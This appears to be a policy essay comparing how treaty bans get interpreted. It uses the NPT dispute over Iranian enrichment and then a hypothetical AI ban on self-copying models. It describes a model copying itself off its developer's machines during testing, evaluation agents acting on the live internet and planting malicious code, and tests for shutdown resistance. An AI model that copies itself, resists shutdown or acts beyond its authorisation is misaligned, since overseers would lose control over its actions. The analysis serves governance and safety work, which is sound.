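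The United States also argues that Iran lost whatever right it had. Iran secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group revealed in August 2002, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement. In a statement to a review conference, reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, the United States complained of "spurious claims" that other states were blocking legitimate nuclear programmes. Christopher Ford, a former American official, wrote in *Obama’s chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (2009) that Iran claimed an absolute right despite these violations.

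Read literally, Article IV makes the right depend only on conformity with Articles I and II, and the duty to accept inspections is in Article III. But the review conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010 all said that states must exercise the right in conformity with Article III as well, which makes it hard for Iran to claim that its violations were irrelevant. Still, "in conformity with" more naturally describes how a state must use a right than a penalty for misusing it, so a state that violates Article III would have to return to compliance but would not automatically lose the right for good.

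Iran has the better argument that peaceful enrichment under inspection is lawful, but the United States argues more convincingly about whether Iran gave others reason to doubt its programme was peaceful. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Such orders override the NPT, so Iran had to obey even if its reading of Article IV was correct. Iran called the orders unlawful and continued enriching.

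### Why nobody can settle it

The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both consent. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for a non-binding advisory opinion, as it did in 1994 on whether nuclear weapons are legal, but it has never asked about enrichment.

The IAEA interprets its inspection agreements with each country. It can find that Iran failed to declare uranium or to let inspectors into a site, and report this to the Security Council, but it has no authority to decide what Article IV means.

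The parties could agree on a meaning themselves, much as the NAFTA governments did for their investment rules. But review conferences customarily adopt their final documents by consensus, so each of the 191 parties has a veto. The 2000 and 2010 language probably passed because both sides could use it. Iran could quote the words on fuel cycle policies, and the United States could quote the reference to Article III.

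### The 2015 deal: numbers instead of a right

The negotiators first tried this approach in an interim agreement in November 2013, which included plans for a "mutually defined enrichment programme" for Iran. President Hassan Rouhani announced that the world had recognised Iran's right to enrich. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, said the agreement did not recognise such a right.

The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set three main limits:

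- **Enrichment level.** For 15 years Iran would not enrich above 3.67%, which is enough for a power station. It had been enriching to almost 20% before the interim agreement.
- **Stockpile.** For 15 years Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level. It had about 10,000 kilograms.
- **Centrifuges.** For ten years Iran would enrich with 5,060 of its oldest machines. It had installed about 19,000.

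American officials chose the combination of limits so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. That gave other governments time to react if Iran did try to build one, so they didn't have to agree on its intentions. The text mentioned Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, which nobody disputed, and stated that the deal set no precedent for rights under the NPT. Each government could then describe the deal at home in the terms it preferred.

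The deal also prohibited particular acts, such as developing computer models of nuclear explosions. This avoided a debate about when weapons research becomes "manufacture".

The deal still left room for interpretation. It put Iran's needs for heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, at 130 tonnes, and in 2016 Iran twice went slightly over. The United States treated the figure as a limit and Iran treated it as an estimate, but Iran shipped the surplus abroad and the deal survived. A harder disagreement arose in 2017, when the IAEA's director reported that Russia did not think the agency had a mandate to check compliance with the deal's list of prohibited acts. A government could accept every item on such a list and still dispute who may check for violations.

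### How the deal collapsed

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, arguing that renewed American sanctions released it from them. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021.

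The deal enforced compliance in an unusual way. If a participant complained to the Security Council of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the sanctions would return if the Council deadlocked.

But governments could still disagree about who had the right to complain. In 2020 the United States tried to restore the sanctions, arguing that it was still a "participant" because a Council resolution listed it as one. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected this. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and they hold that the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China declared the step invalid. Governments have since disagreed about whether the sanctions are in force, and no court can settle the dispute.

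American and Iranian negotiators met several times in the spring of 2025, but the United States eventually demanded an end to all enrichment and Iran refused. On 12 June the IAEA's board again found Iran in violation of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States and Israel began a larger war on 28 February 2026. In May, AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025 since the attacks.

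In April the White House called its opposition to Iranian enrichment a "red line", according to Weiss's *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (2026). By May, Trump was willing to accept a 20-year suspension instead of a permanent ban. In November the Saudi news channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported a Pakistani and Qatari proposal that would let Iran enrich to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the proposal, which is unconfirmed, Iran would dilute its more highly enriched uranium, let inspectors return and receive between $6 billion and $9 billion of its frozen money. Iran's foreign ministry said on 15 November that it was not discussing nuclear details, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

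The stockpile then became the main obstacle. Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'* cites an IAEA estimate that Iran has more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's rule of thumb, that could make nine bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States wants Iran to give the material up, and Russia has offered to take it. The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, counts keeping it in the country among his own red lines. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile.

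### What the rival readings caused

The disagreement about Article IV made compromise harder. In 2004 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment only after Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation, and it resumed nuclear fuel work the next year instead of accepting a lasting halt. A government can more easily reduce the number of centrifuges it runs than give up something it has told its people is an inalienable right. An American president who has called enrichment a red line has similar difficulty abandoning that position.

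The rival readings of the treaty probably did not cause the 2015 deal's collapse or the wars. The United States denied a right to enrich in 2013, accepted limited enrichment in the 2015 deal, withdrew in 2018, demanded zero enrichment in 2025 and may have offered to allow enrichment to 3.67% again in 2026. Its legal position stayed much the same throughout, so something else must explain the changes in policy. The more likely causes are a new president, fear of a stockpile close to bomb grade, Iran's missiles and its hostility with Israel. A court ruling for either side would not have made the stockpile less alarming or led Iran to trust the governments that had bombed it.

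The 2026 review conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, also failed mostly for other reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The paragraph did not address enrichment. Article II already forbids this to every party without nuclear weapons, including Iran, and Iran denies wanting them. Diplomats told the association that Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, while the United States insisted on naming Iran.

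Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the latest conference's failure, but says other disputes, such as those over North Korea and Ukraine, might have prevented an agreement anyway. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Enrichment was not the main reason for any of these three consecutive failures. Under consensus rules, a dispute about something else can prevent treaty parties from agreeing on what the treaty means.

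### The American and Chinese names for the AI dialogue

The United States and China have far less agreed text on AI, but their accounts of it already differ. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't define its terms or provide a way to check compliance. If an AI system detects an attack, recommends a response and gives a general two minutes to approve it, one government could call this human control while the other calls it a formality.

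In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry calls them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

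The two names do no harm while the governments are only talking, and they may even help, as the rival descriptions of the 2013 agreement with Iran did. They would matter in a ban, because American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people. A ban on autonomous super intelligence in weapons could therefore cover a drone's targeting software under the officials' usage but nothing that exists today under the researchers' usage.

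The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced another pair of accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying both countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent's version applies only to military decisions, and one officer could satisfy it by starting an operation and then leaving it to the machines. Xi's also covers civilian AI and seems to require control for as long as the system runs. The day after the meeting, the United States had not yet published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On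 Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

### Which AI terms could become numbers or lists

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other through the channel. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

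Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test and stays for three hours, but nobody is hurt. If the two governments had promised to report "serious incidents", Washington could decide that this wasn't serious, but it would have to tell Beijing if the promise were to report any unauthorised entry into a hospital's network within 24 hours of learning about it. Neither government would need to accept that the agent was out of control.

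Other vague terms could get the same treatment, though with varying success:

| Term | Possible number or listed act | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Two people must each authorise a launch, and no AI system may send the order | Whether people can judge a warning that AI has prepared for them |
| Major military operation | Any attack on the other country's territory, ships or satellites | Cyberattacks and attacks on allies |
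| Super intelligence | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Smaller models that are just as capable |
| Uncontrollable agent | An agent still running a minute after a stop command | Who gives the command, and how many trials to run |

Words about purpose are harder to replace. Whether a model "deceives" its operators may depend on what it is trying to achieve, just as "peaceful" enrichment depends on what a government wants the uranium for. The 2015 deal limited how much damage Iran could do before others noticed, without defining "peaceful". An AI agreement could do the same, for example by forbidding developers to connect more than 100 copies of an untested agent to the internet, whether or not anyone thinks the agent is deceptive.

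The numbers would be harder to check than Iran's. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a centrifuge, but a developer can copy a model in minutes and run it in another country. The numbers would also go out of date faster. Enriching uranium to 90% takes as much work as it did in 1968, while developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. The two governments would have to review a computing threshold perhaps once a year and keep the old one in force until they agreed on a new one, so that neither could escape the limit by refusing to negotiate.

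## The mechanisms compared on one AI ban

The ten cases had such different rules and stakes that it is hard to tell how well their mechanisms would work for AI. It helps to run a single dispute through all of them. Imagine that a treaty contained the following ban, which is invented:

> No party shall permit the release of an AI system that copies itself to computers without their owners' authorisation.

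Real campaigners want a ban similar to the invented one. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines gave self-replication as an example of a red line, and eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists it among AI behaviours but describes it as an ability. Readers of the invented ban disagree on two points, one of which is whether it covers the behaviour or the ability.

### One escape, four readings

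In June 2027 a Canadian company tests a new model. In 30 of 1,000 trials on the company's own sealed-off computers, the model copies itself to a machine it has been told belongs to somebody else. In another test the company leaves the internet connected, and the model copies itself to a computer at a German university, where it runs for two hours before staff delete it. The company adds a filter, sees no copying in 1,000 further trials, and plans to start selling the model in September.

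Four bodies read the ban:

- Canada's regulator thinks a model breaks the ban only if it copies itself after its release. June was just a test, so the company may sell the model.
- Britain's safety institute thinks the ability to copy is enough, so the model should stay off the market until tests show that the ability has gone. It agrees with Canada that a test is not a release.
- A German court, hearing the university's claim for damages, thinks the ban requires actual copying. It finds that the model did copy itself, and that the company released it by letting it reach a computer outside the company's control.
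- The treaty's committee of experts thinks the ability is enough and that the escape was a release. In its view Canada has already broken the treaty and will break it again in September.

All four readings are defensible. "Copies" usually describes something that happens, but it can also describe an ability, since a machine that copies documents is still a copier when it is switched off. The ban's purpose favours the ability reading, because the copies may be impossible to recall once they spread. However, a model's weights are files, and many useful AI agents can move files and run commands, so that reading could outlaw a large share of them. "Release" suggests a decision to let something out, but people also call a gas leak a release.

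Tests sometimes reach the outside world. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, describes a cyber evaluation that the real British institute reported in August 2026. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, and it stopped the runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. If one of those agents had copied itself to a stranger's computer, the institute's own safety test would have counted as a breach under the committee's reading.

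### What each mechanism would do

A central court like the EU's Court of Justice would at first resolve only half of the dispute. The German judge can ask it whether the escape was a release, which the judge needs to know to decide the case. But the model did copy itself, so whether the ability to do so would be enough on its own is a hypothetical question, and the Court of Justice does not answer those. If the judge asked in October 2027, the answer would arrive around March 2029 at the court's usual speed. By then the company would have been selling the model for a year and a half, and the court still could not take up the other question until somebody challenged the sale.

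A board of regulators would reach both questions sooner. Under the system that produced the WhatsApp fine, Canada would have to show the other regulators its draft clearance, and they could object to its readings of "copies" and "release" at the same time. The British institute would have no vote because it isn't a regulator. The board's decision would bind the regulators but not necessarily the German court.

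Conditional deference would be the fastest mechanism. If Japan had agreed to trust Canada's clearances unless they were manifestly deficient, the model could go on sale in both countries on the same day. But Canada's reading has support in the text, so Japan could hardly call it deficient. Japan would end up accepting a lenient reading when it had only meant to trust Canada's testing. This was less of a problem in *Bosphorus* because the two courts were responsible for different texts. Countries that share a single ban should probably defer only on facts, such as the 30 copies in 1,000 trials, and decide for themselves what the ban means.

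Mutual reference might bring the German court and the Canadian regulator closer. After reading the Canadian decision, the court could hold that the escape was a release because the company had left the internet connected, without deciding whether a breakout from a sealed test would also be one. The regulator could accept that without giving up much. But the judges would need published reasons, and agreement could be slow. Courts interpreting "accident" in air law took three years to agree on whether blood clots counted.

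The governments could settle both questions on one page with a joint interpretation, as the NAFTA governments did in 2001. They could also be more precise than a court, for example by exempting only tests on sealed-off computers. But Canada would have to sign, and a Canadian company's model is at stake. If Canada agreed only on condition that an accidental escape never counts as a release, the university would probably lose a claim it had already brought.

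The expert committee has published its reading, and Canada can reject it, as employers did in the dispute over the right to strike. The German court could still cite the reading to support its own view of "release".

The no-undercut rule of the export control groups could help only if the country that refuses the model decides first. If Britain's regulator had followed its institute and refused the model in August, Canada would have had to hear Britain's reasons before approving the sale. But a company that knew how the two countries read the ban would apply in Canada first, when there would be no British refusal to discuss.

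Agreed numbers would replace the disputed words, as in the 2015 nuclear deal. A model might fail if it copies itself in more than one in 10,000 trials, and an escape might count as a release if a copy runs outside the developer's computers for more than ten minutes. The June escape would then be a release. The company's 1,000 clean trials would be too few to pass, because a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a copy to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000.

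Governments have to choose such numbers politically, even though they look technical. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. A limit of one copy in 10,000 trials would likewise reflect how much risk governments accept, which is awkward for a ban that is supposed to have no exceptions.

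The times in this table come from the original cases, and an AI treaty could set shorter deadlines:

| Mechanism | Who decides | How long | Whom it binds | If a body or state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central court (EU references) | Judges of one court | About 17 months | National courts | A national court may reject the ruling, as Germany's did in 2020 |
| Board of regulators (WhatsApp) | Regulators, by majority | About eight months | National regulators | It can sue, but normally has to comply meanwhile |
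| Conditional deference (*Bosphorus*) | The trusted body | Days, once the trust exists | Only those that agreed to defer | They examine the model themselves |
| Mutual reference ("accident" in air law) | Each court for itself | Years | Nobody | Both readings stand |
| Joint interpretation (NAFTA) | All the governments | About four months | Tribunals, if the treaty provides for it | One refusal blocks it |
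| Expert reading (right to strike) | An independent committee | Possibly decades to win acceptance | Nobody | The dispute goes on unless a court can take it |
| No-undercut consultation (export controls) | Each regulator, after hearing the other | Ten working days for a reply under EU law | Members, but only to consult | The second regulator can still approve |
| Agreed numbers (2015 nuclear deal) | The governments, by negotiation | About 20 months | Governments that accept them | A government can withdraw, as the United States did in 2018 |

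### Speed, independence and refusal

In all these cases, one interpretation prevailed only where the bodies applying the rule accepted the authority behind it or could not avoid that authority. For example, American courts accepted agencies' interpretations under Chevron, while the two international courts that disagreed about the control of armed groups had no such authority above them.

The mechanisms differ most in how they trade speed against independence. Ministers can act within months, but they have companies to protect. Judges and expert committees are more detached and much slower. The mechanisms also differ in which mistakes they can correct. The board and the joint interpretation can correct a reading that is too strict or too lenient. Courts hear mostly from companies that consider a reading too strict. Consultation can protect a strict reading if it comes first, while deference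 spreads the trusted body's reading, whether good or bad.

None of the eight mechanisms can reliably bind a powerful state that refuses. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. A central court or a voting board therefore seems unachievable for now in any treaty that includes the United States.

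Unanimous agreement is no easier to reach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva in November. The talks required everyone's agreement, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, so the countries gave themselves two more years. A government that can block a rule this way could also block a joint interpretation of it.

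Other countries could put economic pressure on a government that refuses. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements. If those countries followed the committee's reading, the Canadian company might remove its model's ability to copy itself even though its own regulator didn't ask for that.

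### Which reading applies in the meantime

The company wants to sell the model in September, and most of these mechanisms would not settle the dispute by then. A treaty therefore needs a rule about which reading applies in the meantime. In the cases, WhatsApp had to follow the board's reading while it sued, whereas Iran and the United States each followed their own.

One option is to apply the strictest reading that any of the four bodies has published. The model would stay off the market, and if the strict reading was wrong, the company would have lost only time. But a government could use this rule to block a foreign rival. For instance, it could announce that owners have to authorise copying in writing. An AI assistant that installs itself on a user's second phone after one tap would then break the ban.

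The strictest reading may not be the safest either. Under the committee's reading, the company must prove through testing that its model cannot copy itself, but risks a breach whenever a test goes wrong. Developers would probably run fewer realistic tests and learn less about what their models do.

Another option is a standstill until the dispute is over. A model that is not on sale stays off the market, and one that is already on sale stays there but cannot enter new countries. A company that expected trouble could release its model in August, before anyone objected, and keep selling it during the dispute. A competitor could block a rival's release or expansion by filing one weak objection after another.

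International courts already have a similar tool. The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect the rights at stake while it hears a case, and it held in 2001 that these orders are binding. But to issue them, the court needs at least an apparent basis for jurisdiction, which is often missing in disputes between great powers.

If the treaty provides no interim rule, each body will follow its own reading, and companies will apply to the most lenient regulator. This is tolerable for many products, because a strict country can still keep them out. It works badly for this ban, because a model that escapes in Canada can copy itself to British computers however strictly Britain reads the treaty.

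A short standstill looks like the best choice here. Once a body named in the treaty objected and published its evidence, the company would have to delay the release for 60 days, and only a court or board could extend the delay. To keep companies from gaining by rushing a release, the treaty could also let the standstill suspend sales of any model released in the previous 60 days. Tests on sealed-off computers would continue. A mistaken objection would cost the company two months of sales, but if the objection proved right and the model was already out, it might be impossible to find every copy.

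Governments may also have to deal with an escape before they agree on how to interpret the ban. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, argues that a global agreement could take years and that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground. The United States and China agreed on one such safeguard, an incident channel, in September 2026, but they have no shared definition of an AI incident, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

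### What AI treaty proposals provide

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* counts about a dozen proposed AI treaties. The better-known ones seem to focus more on what to limit and how to monitor it than on who decides what the limits mean.

The proposals would give the job of interpreting the red line to different bodies. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The British institute's reading would count for much more than it does in the invented dispute, though the institutes would have to agree on what "unacceptable" means. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no authority to decide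 what the Non-Proliferation Treaty means.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention covers dispute settlement, but it only requires the parties to negotiate or choose another peaceful method, so no court decides unless they agree to use one.

In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the EU asked the United Nations to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Tribune's summary of the call does not mention anyone ruling on disputed wording. China had already proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. In *Юрист Сазонова о регулировании ИИ*, an interview from the Russian state media outlet Vesti.ru, a law professor said that this organisation had been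 founded in Shanghai and would work on standards. If both bodies came to exist, they could publish different readings of the same ban.

Daley comes closest to solving the problem in advance. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing power. A joint secretariat would compare the records, and the two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. But he warns that better monitoring can reveal secrets, so governments may prefer to leave some uncertainty.

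International lawyers have mostly been arguing for creating a treaty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying advanced AI can be verified and independently audited.

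Mutual restraint depends on each side being able to tell restraint from cheating, which is harder when they interpret the ban differently. Even if Canada honestly believed that a test was not a release, a government that disagreed would see a violation and might stop complying itself. An auditor could confirm that a copy ran in Germany for two hours, but could not settle whether that counted as a release.

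The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky is more confident about drafting, saying in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that lawyers can turn whatever red line politicians agree on into fairly watertight rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports the more cautious view that bans have historically worked better than some alternatives but require specifying the harm. The invented ban supports this caution, since its two disputed words are ordinary, and a drafter could easily have thought them clear.

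The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone that development, potentially for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties need not enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it there. Governments could easily disagree about which measures are reasonable.

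A related draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its authors call it illustrative. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This is a strictest-reading rule tied to limits fixed in advance, so a rival government could not stretch it as easily as a vague word. The invented ban could likewise presume that a model "copies itself" if it did so in a sealed test, until the developer shows otherwise.

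Under Article III, a new agency would have a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat, but no court. The conference would consider compliance matters that the council reported to it, so governments would be judging each other and sometimes themselves. Article I refers to a dispute process meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these actions are based on the right of self-defence and may have to be pre-emptive. A government that was sure of its own reading could therefore claim it had no time to wait for the dispute process.

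## Whether several readings help or harm a safety-critical ban

If every regulator reads a ban the same way, companies know what to expect, but a mistake in that reading affects every country at once. Some scholars therefore think several independent readers are better than one. For a ban on dangerous AI, whether several readings help or harm depends largely on whether one body's refusal is enough to stop a release or one body's approval is enough to allow it.

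### The case for several readers

While the International Law Commission was still studying the difficulties of fragmentation, Burke-White (2005) argued in *International Legal Pluralism* that international law was becoming a pluralist system rather than fragmenting, and that this could strengthen its rules and institutions. The political scientist Amitav Acharya took a similar view in a 2016 article cited by Chesterman and subtitled "Fragmentation May Be Inevitable and Creative".

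Nobody yet knows the best way to test for most dangerous behaviour, so AI regulators have a practical reason to want different tests. Suppose Britain tests whether a model resists shutdown by ordering it to stop, while South Korea gives the order when the model has almost finished a long task. If only the Korean test finds resistance, both countries learn something that a single body with one test might have missed.

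When several bodies interpret the same rule, they can also correct each other. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland's view that the coded phone numbers were not personal data would have stood if no other authority had disagreed. But the correction took effect only because a board could choose between the readings.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) add two arguments against centralisation from the history of other international institutions. First, central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Second, a central body gives lobbyists a single target. They mention undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They argue that a dispersed system fails completely only if all its institutions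 fail at once.

Spreading interpretation across several bodies may not prevent capture, because a powerful company or government can send people to every forum and a small charity cannot. This concern seems justified for AI, where the regulated companies are among the richest in the world.

### The case for one reader

When several bodies interpret a ban, companies and governments can also choose which one to turn to. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. They found that the United States led most successful moves of this kind. Weaker parties sometimes benefit too, as when campaigners took the landmine ban out of slow UN talks and won a treaty in 1997. Cihon and colleagues conclude that such forum shopping can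 help or hurt.

Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, are much more critical. They were answering scholars who saw competition between institutions as a healthy market. In their view, powerful states deliberately keep international law in pieces, because only they can afford to work in all the pieces and change them. They describe four strategies, which are easy to imagine for AI:

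- Governments make many narrow agreements. If one treaty covers AI in nuclear command and another covers biological weapons, a small country can't trade its support on one for a concession on the other.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, so weaker states have less time to build alliances.
- They give the bodies that apply a treaty very little authority.
- They threaten to leave, or take the subject to another institution.

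AI governance fits this description fairly well. Governments have discussed AI at a series of summits, and most safety institutes cannot enforce anything. But AI governance would probably look much the same if governments were only cautious and slow, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they are following a strategy.

Recent evidence suggests that governments have a growing choice of forums. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI agreements and institutions. The Western-led ones mostly admit countries with shared values and emphasise rights and safety. China's proposed organisation would admit any sovereign state and emphasise development. When the study appeared in June, the organisation had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. If it did begin to interpret AI bans, a government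 that disliked one group's reading could seek a more favourable one from the other.

Developers also face uncertainty. If five countries read a ban differently, a company can build for the strictest reading, make several versions, or sell only where it is sure of the law. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects governments and companies to weigh the drawbacks of such fragmentation against the risk that firms exploit the most permissive rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but he expects the stakes to make wider agreement difficult.

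*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that divergence is "not a failure". In its examples, such as credit decisions and medical diagnosis, one country's lenient rule mostly affects that country's own people, so the commentary is a poor guide to models that can spread across borders.

### Five bodies with independent errors

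To test both cases, suppose five bodies examine each new model. Each body misses 20% of real breaches of the ban and condemns 10% of lawful models. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that one body's mistake does not change the chance of another's.

If one refusal stops a release, an illegal model is released only if all five bodies miss the breach, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But the same rule blocks 41% of lawful models, because the probability that all five bodies clear a lawful model is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

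If one approval is enough to release a model, the five bodies stop an illegal model only if all of them catch it. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so 67% of illegal models are released. The bodies almost never block a lawful model, because all five would have to wrongly judge it illegal (0.1⁵, or 0.001%).

Under majority rule, an illegal model gets out if at least three bodies miss the breach:

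- Exactly three miss it: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%. (There are ten ways to choose three bodies out of five.)
- Exactly four miss it: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%.
- All five miss it: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%.

The total is 5.8%. The same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 shows that a majority blocks 0.9% of lawful models.

A single body would approve 20% of illegal models and block 10% of lawful ones. Of the three rules discussed so far, only majority rule improves on both figures. If one approval is enough, the extra bodies more than triple the share of illegal models that are released. The claim that a dispersed system fails only when every part fails is therefore true only if each part can stop a release on its own.

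Whether any one body should have the power to refuse a model depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are illegal. Compared with majority rule, letting any one body refuse would stop about 0.6 more illegal models per 100 and block about 36 more lawful ones. It would be the better rule if releasing an illegal model did more than about 60 times as much harm as blocking a lawful one. That is easy to believe of a model that can copy itself across the internet, but much less obvious for an image generator with an imperfect filter.

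### Five bodies that make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that regulators miss breaches independently, because they may use the same public tests and rely on the same information from the developer. Suppose each regulator still misses 20% of breaches, but half of those misses come from a gap in a test they all use. All five then miss the same 10% of breaches. Each independently misses about 11% of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%.

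If one refusal stops a release, 10% of illegal models now get out, about 300 times as many as before. The table also assumes that half of each body's wrongful refusals have a common cause:

| What stops a release | Illegal models released, independent errors | Lawful models blocked, independent errors | Illegal models released, half the errors shared | Lawful models blocked, half the errors shared |
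|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | 0.03% | 41% | 10% | 28% |
| Two refusals | 0.7% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Three refusals (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% | 11% | 5% |
| Five refusals (one approval is enough) | 67% | 0.001% | 50% | 5% |

When the bodies share errors, requiring two refusals to block a model is almost as safe as requiring one, and it blocks only a quarter as many lawful models. Making the bodies' tests less alike would be better still, but even then the strictest rule, under which one refusal is enough, would block many lawful models.

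The calculation also treats every disagreement as a mistake, but some disagreements are about what the ban means. Suppose four bodies think a ban on models that "copy themselves" covers only actual copying, and a fifth thinks it covers the ability to copy. If one refusal stops a release, the fifth body's reading governs every case, however well the other four test. This effect would be permanent, whereas the interim rule discussed earlier applies the strictest reading only during a dispute.

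### One 24-hour limit, three results

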